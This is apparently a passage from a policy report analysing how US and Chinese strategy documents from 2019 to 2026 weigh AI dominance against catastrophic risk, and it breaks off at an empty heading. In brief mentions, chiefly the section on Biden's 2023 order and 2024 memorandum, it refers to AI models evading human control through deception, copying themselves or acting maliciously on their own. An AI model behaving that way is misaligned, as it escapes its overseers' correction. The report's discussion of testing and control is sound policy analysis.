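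*Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump answered the next day. He continued on social media the day after. His statements and Amodei's fall roughly into the following groups.

| | Amodei | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Slowing down would buy time for safety work without giving up the American lead | "Whoever wins AI wins" |
| Belief about danger | A swarm could do catastrophic damage within a year or so | Critics are raising "things that won't happen" |
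| Belief about the rival | Coordination may be possible, but compliance is hard to verify | Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way |

Amodei bases his case mostly on the danger, and he says events changed his mind. He also thinks restraint has become more valuable. In 2023, when others proposed a pause, he thought developers would have had little use for the time, because models were too weak for them to learn much about controlling stronger ones. He does not ask Washington in the essay to care less about being ahead.

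Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a very high *V*, and his phrase "things that won't happen" implies a *p* close to zero. If *p* is zero, anyone who likes a lead even slightly more than mutual restraint will press ahead, so these remarks don't show what Trump would do if he thought the risk was 10 percent. He also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. If he means it, he sees a lead as protection and slowing down as a danger.

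The claim about Xi matters because even someone who fears catastrophe has a reason to race if a rival won't stop. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that a day earlier China's minister of state security had published a warning that AI endangers the country's security. But the minister also called AI the main battleground of technological competition. Xi was due at the White House later that month, which gave Trump some reason to sound uninterested in a deal.

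These beliefs may depend on what the speakers want. The president wants data centers built and has called them and AI the greatest engine of economic development in history, so he has a motive to doubt a danger that would stop construction. Company heads have motives to exaggerate the danger. All of them spoke publicly a few weeks before midterm elections in which AI had become an issue.

### Division in Washington

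House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump's policy but did not share his view of the danger. Johnson wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away," and said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution," according to Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. He opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us." He was assuming the United States would stop alone, the scenario the American Enterprise Institute argued against in 2025. If China verifiably stopped too, Johnson would have much less reason to object, but Trump would still not believe in the danger.

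Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in an interview that he wanted "decisive action now so that we can slow down" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). That implies a risk high enough to justify losing some speed. In that remark, Jeffries did not say how China would respond or how much of a lead he would give up. Over the following days, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). They gave up little by asking, since a minority party can't schedule votes and asking helped them in the campaign.

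David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave no estimate of the danger. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he told the company heads. He said he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but they should stop pretending they needed permission. Sacks also suspected their motives. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hobble newer competitors, and pointed out that the companies would face huge liability claims after a damaging cyberattack.

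Sacks may be right about the motives, but his remedy doesn't address the prisoner's dilemma that the companies described. It in effect leaves each company to act by itself, and a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, just as a country does. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress while Trump remained opposed to regulation. This fits the account that a government has no settled ranking. But much of the disagreement was about facts, such as whether the danger is real and whether China would exploit a pause, and people who disagree about facts may still want the same outcome. None of the three replies addressed a limit that China would also follow, so they don't show where the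 speakers would rank mutual restraint.

### The 1942 calculation

The United States government has previously gone ahead with a project after its own scientists asked whether it might end life on Earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, working on the atomic bomb, suggested that an explosion might be hot enough to start a runaway fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. J. Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project. Hans Bethe, another physicist, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures and said forty years later, "I didn't believe it from the first minute," according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller and two colleagues later calculated that there was no danger even at temperatures well above what a fission bomb would produce. Energy losses to radiation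 in air always exceed the gains from the reactions, according to their report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends to governments today Compton's limit of about three in a million, a figure that comes from an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Under the formula, a person who stops at that limit thinks the catastrophe is more than 300,000 times as bad as the gain from going ahead is good. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending humanity, which is close to the reverse of "better dead than Red." So if Buck reported him correctly, Compton preferred defeat to catastrophe and approved the test anyway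 because he thought the chance of catastrophe was tiny. Someone who knew only that the Americans had tested the bomb could easily have concluded that they would risk the planet to win a war.

The figure is unreliable. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* also draws on Buck but gives Compton's calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, and one number may be a garbled version of the other. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. That would make this an even clearer case of belief, since people who saw no chance of disaster would not have had to decide how much they feared it.

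The Manhattan Project offers limited reassurance about AI. Its physicists could calculate the risk of igniting the atmosphere from known laws of radiation and fusion. Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system that way, and informed people's estimates differ enormously, so a leader who accepts a "three in a million" risk from AI is relying on a judgment about whom to believe. Fear of a German bomb had helped to start the project, but Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the test went ahead in July. The war with Japan was still going on, so this doesn't prove that the Americans wanted the weapon for its own sake, but it does show that a government can keep racing after its original reason has gone.

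### Telling belief from value

The best evidence would be a change of policy soon after new information about the danger, while little else changed. A White House decision in June 2026 came fairly close. The government banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because the United States had no safety law written for AI. An administration that put the lead above everything would probably not have withdrawn two leading American models. The ban is therefore evidence that this government will make some sacrifice to reduce a danger it believes in. But the ban was short, affected one company and was motivated by fear of misuse, so it is very weak evidence of how much the government would sacrifice to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

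The evidence from September is more ambiguous. On September 29, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary safety standards. Trump may have revised his estimate of the danger a little. He may equally have noticed that voters were worried, and a voluntary accord is an easy way to reassure them. On the same day he promised never to stifle AI and added that "we're leading by a lot." A government that races only because it fears falling behind should be more willing to slow down when it thinks it is far ahead, so the remark slightly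 favors the explanation that he wants a lead. The remark is weak evidence because someone who sees no danger has no reason to slow down, however large the lead.

An unchanged policy is also hard to interpret. Trump attributed the warnings to "negative forces", and Sacks attributed them partly to commercial interest. If officials distrust the people giving a warning, it may not change their estimate of the risk, and we then can't infer their values from their decision to carry on. The test works only if leaders believed the warning. Anonymous risk estimates from national security practitioners can help establish whether they did, since people have less reason to use anonymous answers as propaganda.

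Another clue is whether a government will pay to find out how large the risk is. Suppose both governments in the earlier example think there is a nine-in-ten chance that pressing ahead carries no risk of catastrophe and a one-in-ten chance that it carries a 10 percent risk. Each puts the overall risk at 1 percent and, without more information, presses ahead. The fearful government would stop if it learned that the risk was 10 percent. Knowing this in advance would raise its average payoff from 90 to 96, so a reliable test is worth up to 6 to it. The test is worth nothing to the relaxed government, which would press ahead whatever the result. Governments also test AI systems for other reasons, such as to check whether they work or whether criminals can misuse them. The relevant tests are therefore those of whether developers could lose control of a system, run by people who can delay its release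 if the result is bad.

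## How United States strategy documents ranked risk and dominance, 2019 to 2026

In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked the order within days of returning to office in January 2025. The revocation could mean that dominance replaced safety as the first American priority that month, or that both presidents put American leadership first and differed only in the weight they gave to risk. The difference matters to a foreign government considering negotiations with Washington, because a deal may not outlast the president who signs it if the ranking changes with elections. If leadership always came first, even a president who feared AI would have turned down a deal that made the United States give up its lead.

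Four questions help compare the documents: which aim comes first, whether reducing risk is an aim or only a limit, which risks are named, and whom the document binds. Reducing risk is an aim when a president tells officials to reduce a danger for its own sake. It is only a limit when they must pursue something else, such as faster adoption, without causing a particular harm. Whom a document binds depends on its type. In an executive order, a president instructs the executive branch, and the order reaches private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Presidential memoranda work in much the same way. Plans and commission reports bind nobody until someone acts on them.

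### Leadership within limits, 2019 and 2021

Trump's Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), calls continued American leadership "of paramount importance" to the country's economic and national security. It commits the government to "sustain and enhance" the American position in AI research and use. The order treats risk as a limit on that aim. Agencies should reduce barriers to AI while protecting privacy, civil liberties and national security, and they should build public trust so that Americans get the full benefit of the technology. The order mentions attacks on AI systems and foreign acquisition of American technology, but not catastrophic risks. It also gives agencies wide discretion, requiring those that fund research to "consider" AI a priority, as appropriate to their missions.

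Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who later coauthored *Superintelligence Strategy*. NSCAI's *The Final Report*, delivered in March 2021, offers a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era," and The Washington Times (2021) quotes it as saying "we must win the AI competition" with China. According to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*, the strategy has two pillars, defending America against AI-related threats and winning the technology competition. Threats come first in that list, but much of the danger comes from adversaries using AI, which is a reason to build more of it.

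The commission did consider one kind of mutual restraint, a global ban on autonomous weapons. It opposed the ban partly because it thought nobody could verify compliance and expected Russia and China to break their promises. It also believed that armed forces could use well-tested autonomous weapons lawfully. The objection about cheating depends on what rivals would do, so it doesn't show how the commissioners would have ranked a ban that both sides could verify.

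### Biden's order and memorandum, 2023 and 2024

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with the statement that AI has potential for "both promise and peril." The first of its eight principles is that AI "must be safe and secure." Reducing risk is therefore an aim of the order, and the risks it lists range from fraud, discrimination and job losses to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control through deception. The second principle is that responsible innovation will allow the United States to lead in AI.

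Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defense, to make companies report on their most powerful models. The requirement did not let officials stop companies from building them. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protection of finished models against theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, including whether a model could copy itself. Until officials set a better threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days, also had to report them.

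A year later Biden signed a memorandum for the national security agencies, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Its first objective is that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI." Leadership is now the goal, and safety describes the kind of AI the country should lead in developing. The memorandum warns that the government risks "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it does not act with "responsible speed."

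To address the dangers, the memorandum asked the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test at least two leading models before release, if the companies agreed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other models with such abilities. Accompanying guidance limited the government's own use of AI. For example, it barred agencies from removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

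Biden issued both texts, so a change of government can't explain the difference in emphasis. The intended audiences probably explain much of it. He addressed the 2023 order to civilian agencies, companies and the public, and the memorandum mainly to officials whose job includes staying ahead of rivals.

### Dominance in 2025

In January 2025, three days after his inauguration, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces its policy, which is to "sustain and enhance" American "dominance" in AI in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. This is largely a return to Trump's 2019 order, which used the same verbs but spoke of a "leadership position" rather than "dominance." The new order also leaves out privacy and civil liberties, which the 2019 order had set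 as limits. Its drafters were most concerned about ideological bias in AI systems.

Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's web page for the result, begins with a "race to achieve global dominance." It says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. A race to build the largest ecosystem is a contest for customers as much as for the most capable model, so it fits the growth account of government motives at least as well as the relative-advantage account.

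The plan is more cautious than its slogan. It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a research program under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control methods and resistance to attack. It also recommends better evaluation methods across government and industry, government tests of leading models for national security risks, and screening of synthetic DNA orders to stop people from making pathogens.

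These passages are good evidence that Trump's officials had not dismissed risk altogether. The officials justify the research on control by saying that armed forces can't rely on a system they can't predict. That research makes AI more useful without setting the United States back in the race, so it doesn't show what officials would do if safety required them to slow down, and the plan gave nobody the power to delay a model.

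Risk became still less prominent over the following months. Trump's November order on the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to scientific research, refers to a "race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The National Security Strategy of December 2025, which covers all of foreign policy, mentions AI mostly as a field where American technology and standards should lead the world and where the military should keep its advantage.

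Trump then moved against state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that leadership in AI will promote American "dominance across many domains." It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. Congress had passed no general AI safety law, so state laws were the main American rules that could bind developers. Trump objected that complying with different rules in every state is expensive. A single strict federal law could have solved that problem, but the order called for a framework that would burden companies as little as possible, putting speed ahead of safety rules where the two conflicted.

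### More testing in 2026

The White House published a National Cyber Strategy and a proposal for AI legislation in March 2026, followed in June by Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order attributes the American lead to talent and light regulation, but acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations." The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, must help develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its director then decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models." Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls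 this the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before release.

A developer can also decline. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or government clearance of new models. Even if the NSA found that a model was extremely good at breaking into networks, its developer could release it without breaching the order.

Three days later Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries." Adoption is the first of its four pillars. The third, assurance, requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, and people who worry about loss of control want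 much the same thing. Agencies must also prioritize research on controllability, but "in fulfillment of mission requirements," which again treats control as a quality of a useful tool.

The memorandum also deals with who controls the AI that the armed forces use. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic because the company would not drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Trump told agencies to make sure that no company could disable or secretly alter an AI system on which the armed forces depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States will benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.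 Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. Still, this is one of the few places in these documents where a president risks losing capability, and his aim is to protect the government's authority over its own tools, not to prevent a catastrophe.

In September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which rebranded AI as "Super Intelligence." Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the government now prefers this term. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order left the legal definition unchanged. It still covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which would include an app that suggests films. The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*,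 announces a "race for Super Intelligence." This slogan is almost the same as in 2025, though a reader who knew only the older meaning of "superintelligence" might take it for a new goal.

The answers to the four questions are as follows.

| Document | First aim | Place of risk | Main risks named | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 (Feb. 2019) | Leadership | Limit | Loss of privacy and liberties, attacks on AI, loss of technology | Agencies |
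| NSCAI report (March 2021) | Defense against AI threats, then winning | Aim and limit | Hostile use of AI, China's progress | Nobody |
| Order 14110 (Oct. 2023) | Safe and secure AI | Aim | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control, discrimination, job losses | Agencies; developers must report |
| NSM-25 (Oct. 2024) | Leadership in safe AI | Part of the aim | Losing ground, weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous malicious behavior | Agencies; testing voluntary for developers |
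| Order 14179 (Jan. 2025) | Dominance | Nearly absent | Ideological bias | Agencies |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Dominance | Limit, with some research tasks | Unpredictable models, cyberattacks, weapons, theft | Nobody directly |
| National Security Strategy (Dec. 2025) | For AI, American technology and standards in the lead | Nearly absent | Rivals' progress | Nobody directly |
| Order 14365 (Dec. 2025) | Dominance | Nearly absent | Costly state laws | Agencies, which may sue states |
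| Order 14409 (June 2026) | Innovation and security together | Aim, for cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, theft | Agencies; access voluntary for developers |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Lasting military and intelligence advantage | Limit | Unreliable systems, interference by suppliers, unlawful surveillance | Agencies; suppliers through contracts |
| Order 14434 (Sept. 2026) | New terminology | Not applicable | None | Agencies |

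### Reversal or a change of weight

The best evidence that policy reversed is in the first-aim column. Biden's 2023 principles listed "safe and secure" first, and fifteen months later dominance was the only aim in Trump's stated policy. Trump also removed the only requirement that developers tell the government about dangerous abilities. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) places a similar break in June 2026, when NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum, and describes a shift "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first."

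That description fits Biden's 2023 order better than the 2024 memorandum that Trump was replacing. In the memorandum, Biden had already made leadership the first objective and told agencies to speed up the approval of AI systems. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect national security agencies. He is a former official assessing his own field and may be generous to ideas he shares, but the texts mostly support him. Trump also left Biden's memorandum in force for more than sixteen months, which suggests that he hadn't reversed its priorities, though it may only mean that replacing it wasn't urgent.

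The 2023 order also contains leadership language. Just after promising to govern AI with "the highest urgency," Biden wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment." The order's safety principle is also qualified, since it seeks to address risks "without unduly reducing" AI's benefits. A defender of the reversal reading could fairly discount the leadership phrase because every president writes something similar, but the same reasoning applies to Trump's talk of dominance.

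The order in which drafters list their aims is weaker evidence of their priorities than how they resolve conflicts between those aims. Trump's documents contain at least two such conflicts. He attacked state laws and refused to authorize mandatory licensing, deciding against caution both times. Biden's documents contain fewer. He required paperwork from developers for the sake of safety, which shows that he would accept a small burden on them, but he never told a developer to hold back a model that might extend the American lead.

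Biden's drafters mostly wrote as if leading in AI did not conflict with reducing its risks. The 2024 memorandum says that building facilities to test AI helps to preserve American leadership, and that American leadership helps like-minded countries to reduce the risks of AI. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks NSPM-11 makes a similar assumption by treating speed and safeguards "as joint requirements rather than a trade-off." Drafters who see no conflict have no reason to rank the two aims, so their texts don't show which one they would give up.

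The leadership-first reading therefore describes the stated aims better. No document from either president accepts losing the American lead in order to reduce a risk. But it is misleading to say that "only" the weight given to risk changed, because how much danger a government will tolerate depends on that weight. Biden and Trump could differ as much as the fearful and relaxed governments in the earlier calculation, and their strategies could still open with the same aim. We also can't tell from the texts whether Trump's drafters cared less about a catastrophe or just thought it less likely.

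Neither reading establishes whether Washington prefers mutual restraint to a unilateral lead. In his 2023 order, Biden promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors," but agreeing on principles is a much weaker step than agreeing on a limit. None of the documents sets out what the United States should do if China verifiably held back its most capable systems.

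### One provision that fell and one that survived

The reporting duty ended with the order that created it. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists that order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as defunct. The duty had not been fully in place even under Biden. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular but had not finished it when he left office. Trump later revived contact between developers and government testers on a voluntary basis but did not bring back the duty. His officials seem to have objected more to compulsion than to testing.

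Classified testing of AI's hacking abilities survived the change from Biden to Trump. In 2024 Biden's White House told the NSA to build up, within 120 days, the capacity to test quickly whether models could help with offensive cyber operations. In June 2026 Trump's White House gave the NSA's director the decision on which models cross a threshold of cyber capability. Three days later Trump rescinded the memorandum that contained Biden's instruction, but the task remained. Trump's advisers may have arrived at the idea independently, which would be stronger evidence of a shared priority than if they had kept Biden's wording.

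The testing policy that survived is also narrower. The 2024 memorandum called for tests of biological, chemical and nuclear dangers and of autonomous behavior as well as cyber tests, whereas the June 2026 order sets its threshold by cyber capability alone. The 2025 plan had called for wider testing, so the other dangers were still part of policy, but they were not used to determine which models the government would ask to see early.

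### Drafts, audiences and unfinished work

Signed policy documents often follow internal arguments. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that Trump was about to sign a draft of the June order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the final version scaled back, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical. Either way, the order shows what Trump was willing to sign after his advisers had argued over it, which may not match what any of them wanted most. The May draft was not American policy when it was rejected, but at least part of it became policy twelve days later.

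The government can also present the same policy differently to different audiences. The June order consists largely of instructions to protect networks and find software flaws. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts Trump with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and says that the United States will continue "to dominate globally." It says the administration has "one goal," to deploy "the best and safest tech" rapidly enough to defeat all threats. That sentence combines several goals and doesn't indicate which would take priority. The public cannot read some instructions, because Biden's memorandum came with a classified annex and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11.

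Many tasks are also left to people who didn't write the instructions. Biden signed his memorandum twelve days before the 2024 election. The NSA's 120-day deadline fell on February 21, 2025, a month after he left office, and the deadline for testing two leading models came in April. He could give those instructions without having to find the staff or face complaints from companies. Horowitz sees a different problem in NSPM-11, a gap between its language on accountability and what people believe this White House will carry out.

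Officials can also go further than policy documents suggest. In the same month that Trump signed an order stating that it did not make clearance of new models mandatory, his government briefly banned two of Anthropic's models.

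## What China's plans, rules and speeches put first

On April 25, 2025, Chinese leader Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so top officials, that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges." He also urged them to "win superiority in the field of AI," master advanced chips and spread AI through industry. Like the American strategies, the summary published by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), lists these aims together without ranking them.

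What companies and officials have to do is a better guide to China's priorities, and that depends on the type of text. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, and other ministries issue rules that companies must obey. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues plans and "opinions" that instruct ministries and provinces. The legislature passes five-year plans, but these mostly set goals for officials. Xi's speeches aren't law, but he uses Politburo study sessions to show industry and the bureaucracy what he wants, as Paul Triolo of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the April session.

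Four aims recur in these texts, and the government has put very different amounts of force behind them.

| Aim | Example | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Regime security | AI services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" (2023) | Legal duties on companies, including a security assessment |
| Growth through adoption | AI devices and agents in use above 70 percent by 2027 (2025) | Instructions to every province and ministry |
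| Self-reliance | Chips and software free of foreign control (2025) | State purchasing and subsidies that favor Chinese products |
| Avoiding catastrophe | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response (2025) | Instructions to officials to build these systems |

### Rules on political content

The strictest duties concern what AI services generate. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. They also ban more commonly regulated content, such as terrorist propaganda and obscenity. A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. If the service generates illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model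 and report the case.

These measures cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They would apply to a mediocre public chatbot but not to the country's most capable model if its developer kept it from the public. Biden's reporting duty applied whether or not a model was available to the public. Regulators who mainly feared loss of control would have little reason to wait until a model was publicly available.

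Officials softened their demands on accuracy while drafting the rules, but they kept the ban on subversive content. A draft from April 2023 would have required companies to ensure that generated content was true and their training data accurate. In the final version, officials asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy.

People close to the regulators still use "safety" mainly to mean security and control of information, according to Asia Society's report on the 2026 World AI Conference. Kristy Loke, a contributor to the report, says the State Council told regulators to regulate lightly, with narrow bans that wouldn't deter honest innovators. Companies built strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 under these rules. Censorship has therefore probably slowed China's growth less than one might expect, and its leaders haven't had to show how much growth they would give up for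 it.

AI also helps the party to keep control. In November 2025 Xi led another Politburo session, this time on governing the internet. Introducing its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee Politburo* (2025), CSET concludes that the party still worries about online discussion, but that Xi seems to see AI more as a means of controlling it than as a threat. Three months earlier the State Council (2025) had told officials to use AI for the "precise identification of information" online and for early warning in public security.

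Regime security gives the Communist Party a reason to control AI developers closely, but only a weak reason to stop them. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, argued in DigiChina that Chinese policymakers would tacitly support whatever people end up calling AGI, provided it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms. She rejected the view that the party would never allow very powerful AI because it wouldn't tolerate a machine it couldn't control.

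### Growth through adoption

The State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about 150 billion dollars at the time). The plan describes AI as a new engine of economic development and as a way to help maintain social stability. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Tongji University professor Lu Chuanying traces all later policy to the plan's framework of technology, industry and governance.

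In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI adoption. Its "AI Plus" policy aims for a "penetration rate" above 70 percent for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and above 90 percent by 2030. The policy covers areas as varied as crop breeding, elder care and bids for public contracts, and security is the last of its 14 numbered sections. The policy gives no method for measuring the penetration rate, and smart refrigerators and software agents are hard to count together, so officials could probably claim success fairly easily.

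The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, continues this policy. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan. The opening chapter, in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, acknowledges the problems behind the push for growth: demand is "sluggish," jobs and incomes are under pressure, and the changing population creates new difficulties. A government in this position would want productive AI even if it had no rival.

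Local officials have personal reasons to cooperate because, according to Asia Society, their superiors judge them on jobs, on business and tax revenue, on innovation and on social stability. A mayor who attracts an AI company may do well on the first three, but would probably not be promoted for preventing a catastrophe that might have started in another province.

Adoption could conflict with stability if AI destroys jobs faster than it creates them. The State Council recognized this problem. It told officials to use AI to assess employment risks and to steer resources toward fields likely to create jobs, but it didn't tell them to slow adoption where jobs were disappearing.

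### Self-reliance and the wish to lead

In the April 2025 speech, Xi asked for a concentrated effort on "high-end microchips and foundational software." He wanted a Chinese system of AI hardware and software that no foreign supplier could disrupt. The government is paying for this partly through subsidies, which have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese AI chips. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, reports in DigiChina that the finance ministry has also proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when agencies compare bids.

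Buyers of those chips also give up performance. Practitioners told Asia Society that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and engineers need extra time to adapt models to them. Beijing has gone further by restricting purchases of American chips. The restrictions are much better evidence of Beijing's priorities than a speech, because a government that wanted only rapid growth would let companies buy whatever worked best.

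Still, China may be pursuing self-reliance to protect itself from being cut off from foreign technology. Loke recalls that within weeks of the American sanctions on the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018, Xi told scientists that China could not get core technologies by buying or begging for them. A government with that fear will pay for its own chips even if it has no wish to overtake other countries.

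Chinese leaders do seem to want to overtake other countries, though, or at least to lead in some fields. The Five-Year Plan cites "fierce international competition" and sets out to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications." MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to support advanced technology. In the same piece, researcher Meicen Sun says that five years earlier Chinese science officials still worried about falling too far behind the United States.

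Specialists disagree about what kind of lead Beijing wants. Triolo read the April session as "game on for AI supremacy." Loke read the same summary as evidence that Beijing thinks it can win through adoption, without racing to AGI. Her reading fits the wording of the later plans better. It only partly supports the growth account, though, because a government that wants to win through adoption still cares how it compares with its rival.

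Civilian plans may also understate the wish for relative advantage because they mostly leave out the armed forces. In his chapter of the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian writes that China and the United States both hope AI will change the military status quo in their favor, and he fears they could "win the race but lose security."

### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* complicates any search for fear of catastrophe in these texts. It means both "safety," protection from accidental harm, and "security," protection from deliberate harm, according to a translator's note in CSET's translation of *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. The translator has to choose between the two English words each time *anquan* appears.

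Xi ended his comments on risk in April 2025 by telling officials to ensure that AI is *anquan, kekao, kekong*. CSET translated this as "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI." Xi had used the same three words in 2018, at the Politburo's first study session on AI, but DigiChina translated them as "secure, reliable, and controllable." Because the translations differ, someone who read only the English versions could conclude that Xi had shifted from worrying about attacks on AI to worrying about accidents caused by it.

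The choice between "safe" and "secure" also affects how we read "controllable." After "safe," it suggests machines that obey people, while after "secure" it suggests technology that foreigners can't tamper with or cut off, which is what Xi meant earlier in the speech when he called for "autonomously controllable" software and hardware. The surrounding sentences fit either reading, because officials could use monitoring, early warning and emergency response against a runaway AI system, a cyberattack or a wave of faked videos that brought people into the streets. Xi may well have meant all of these, since the Chinese word covers both safety and security.

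The same problem can make Chinese policy look more or less concerned with catastrophe than it is. If a translator calls the review under the 2023 rules a "safety assessment," an American reader may imagine tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but much of the review concerns political content. A reader could make the opposite mistake with the last section of AI Plus, because CSET's heading mentions "security" while the risks listed include opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic bias. These can all occur without an attacker, so "safety" would fit at least as well.

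### Warnings abroad and instructions at home

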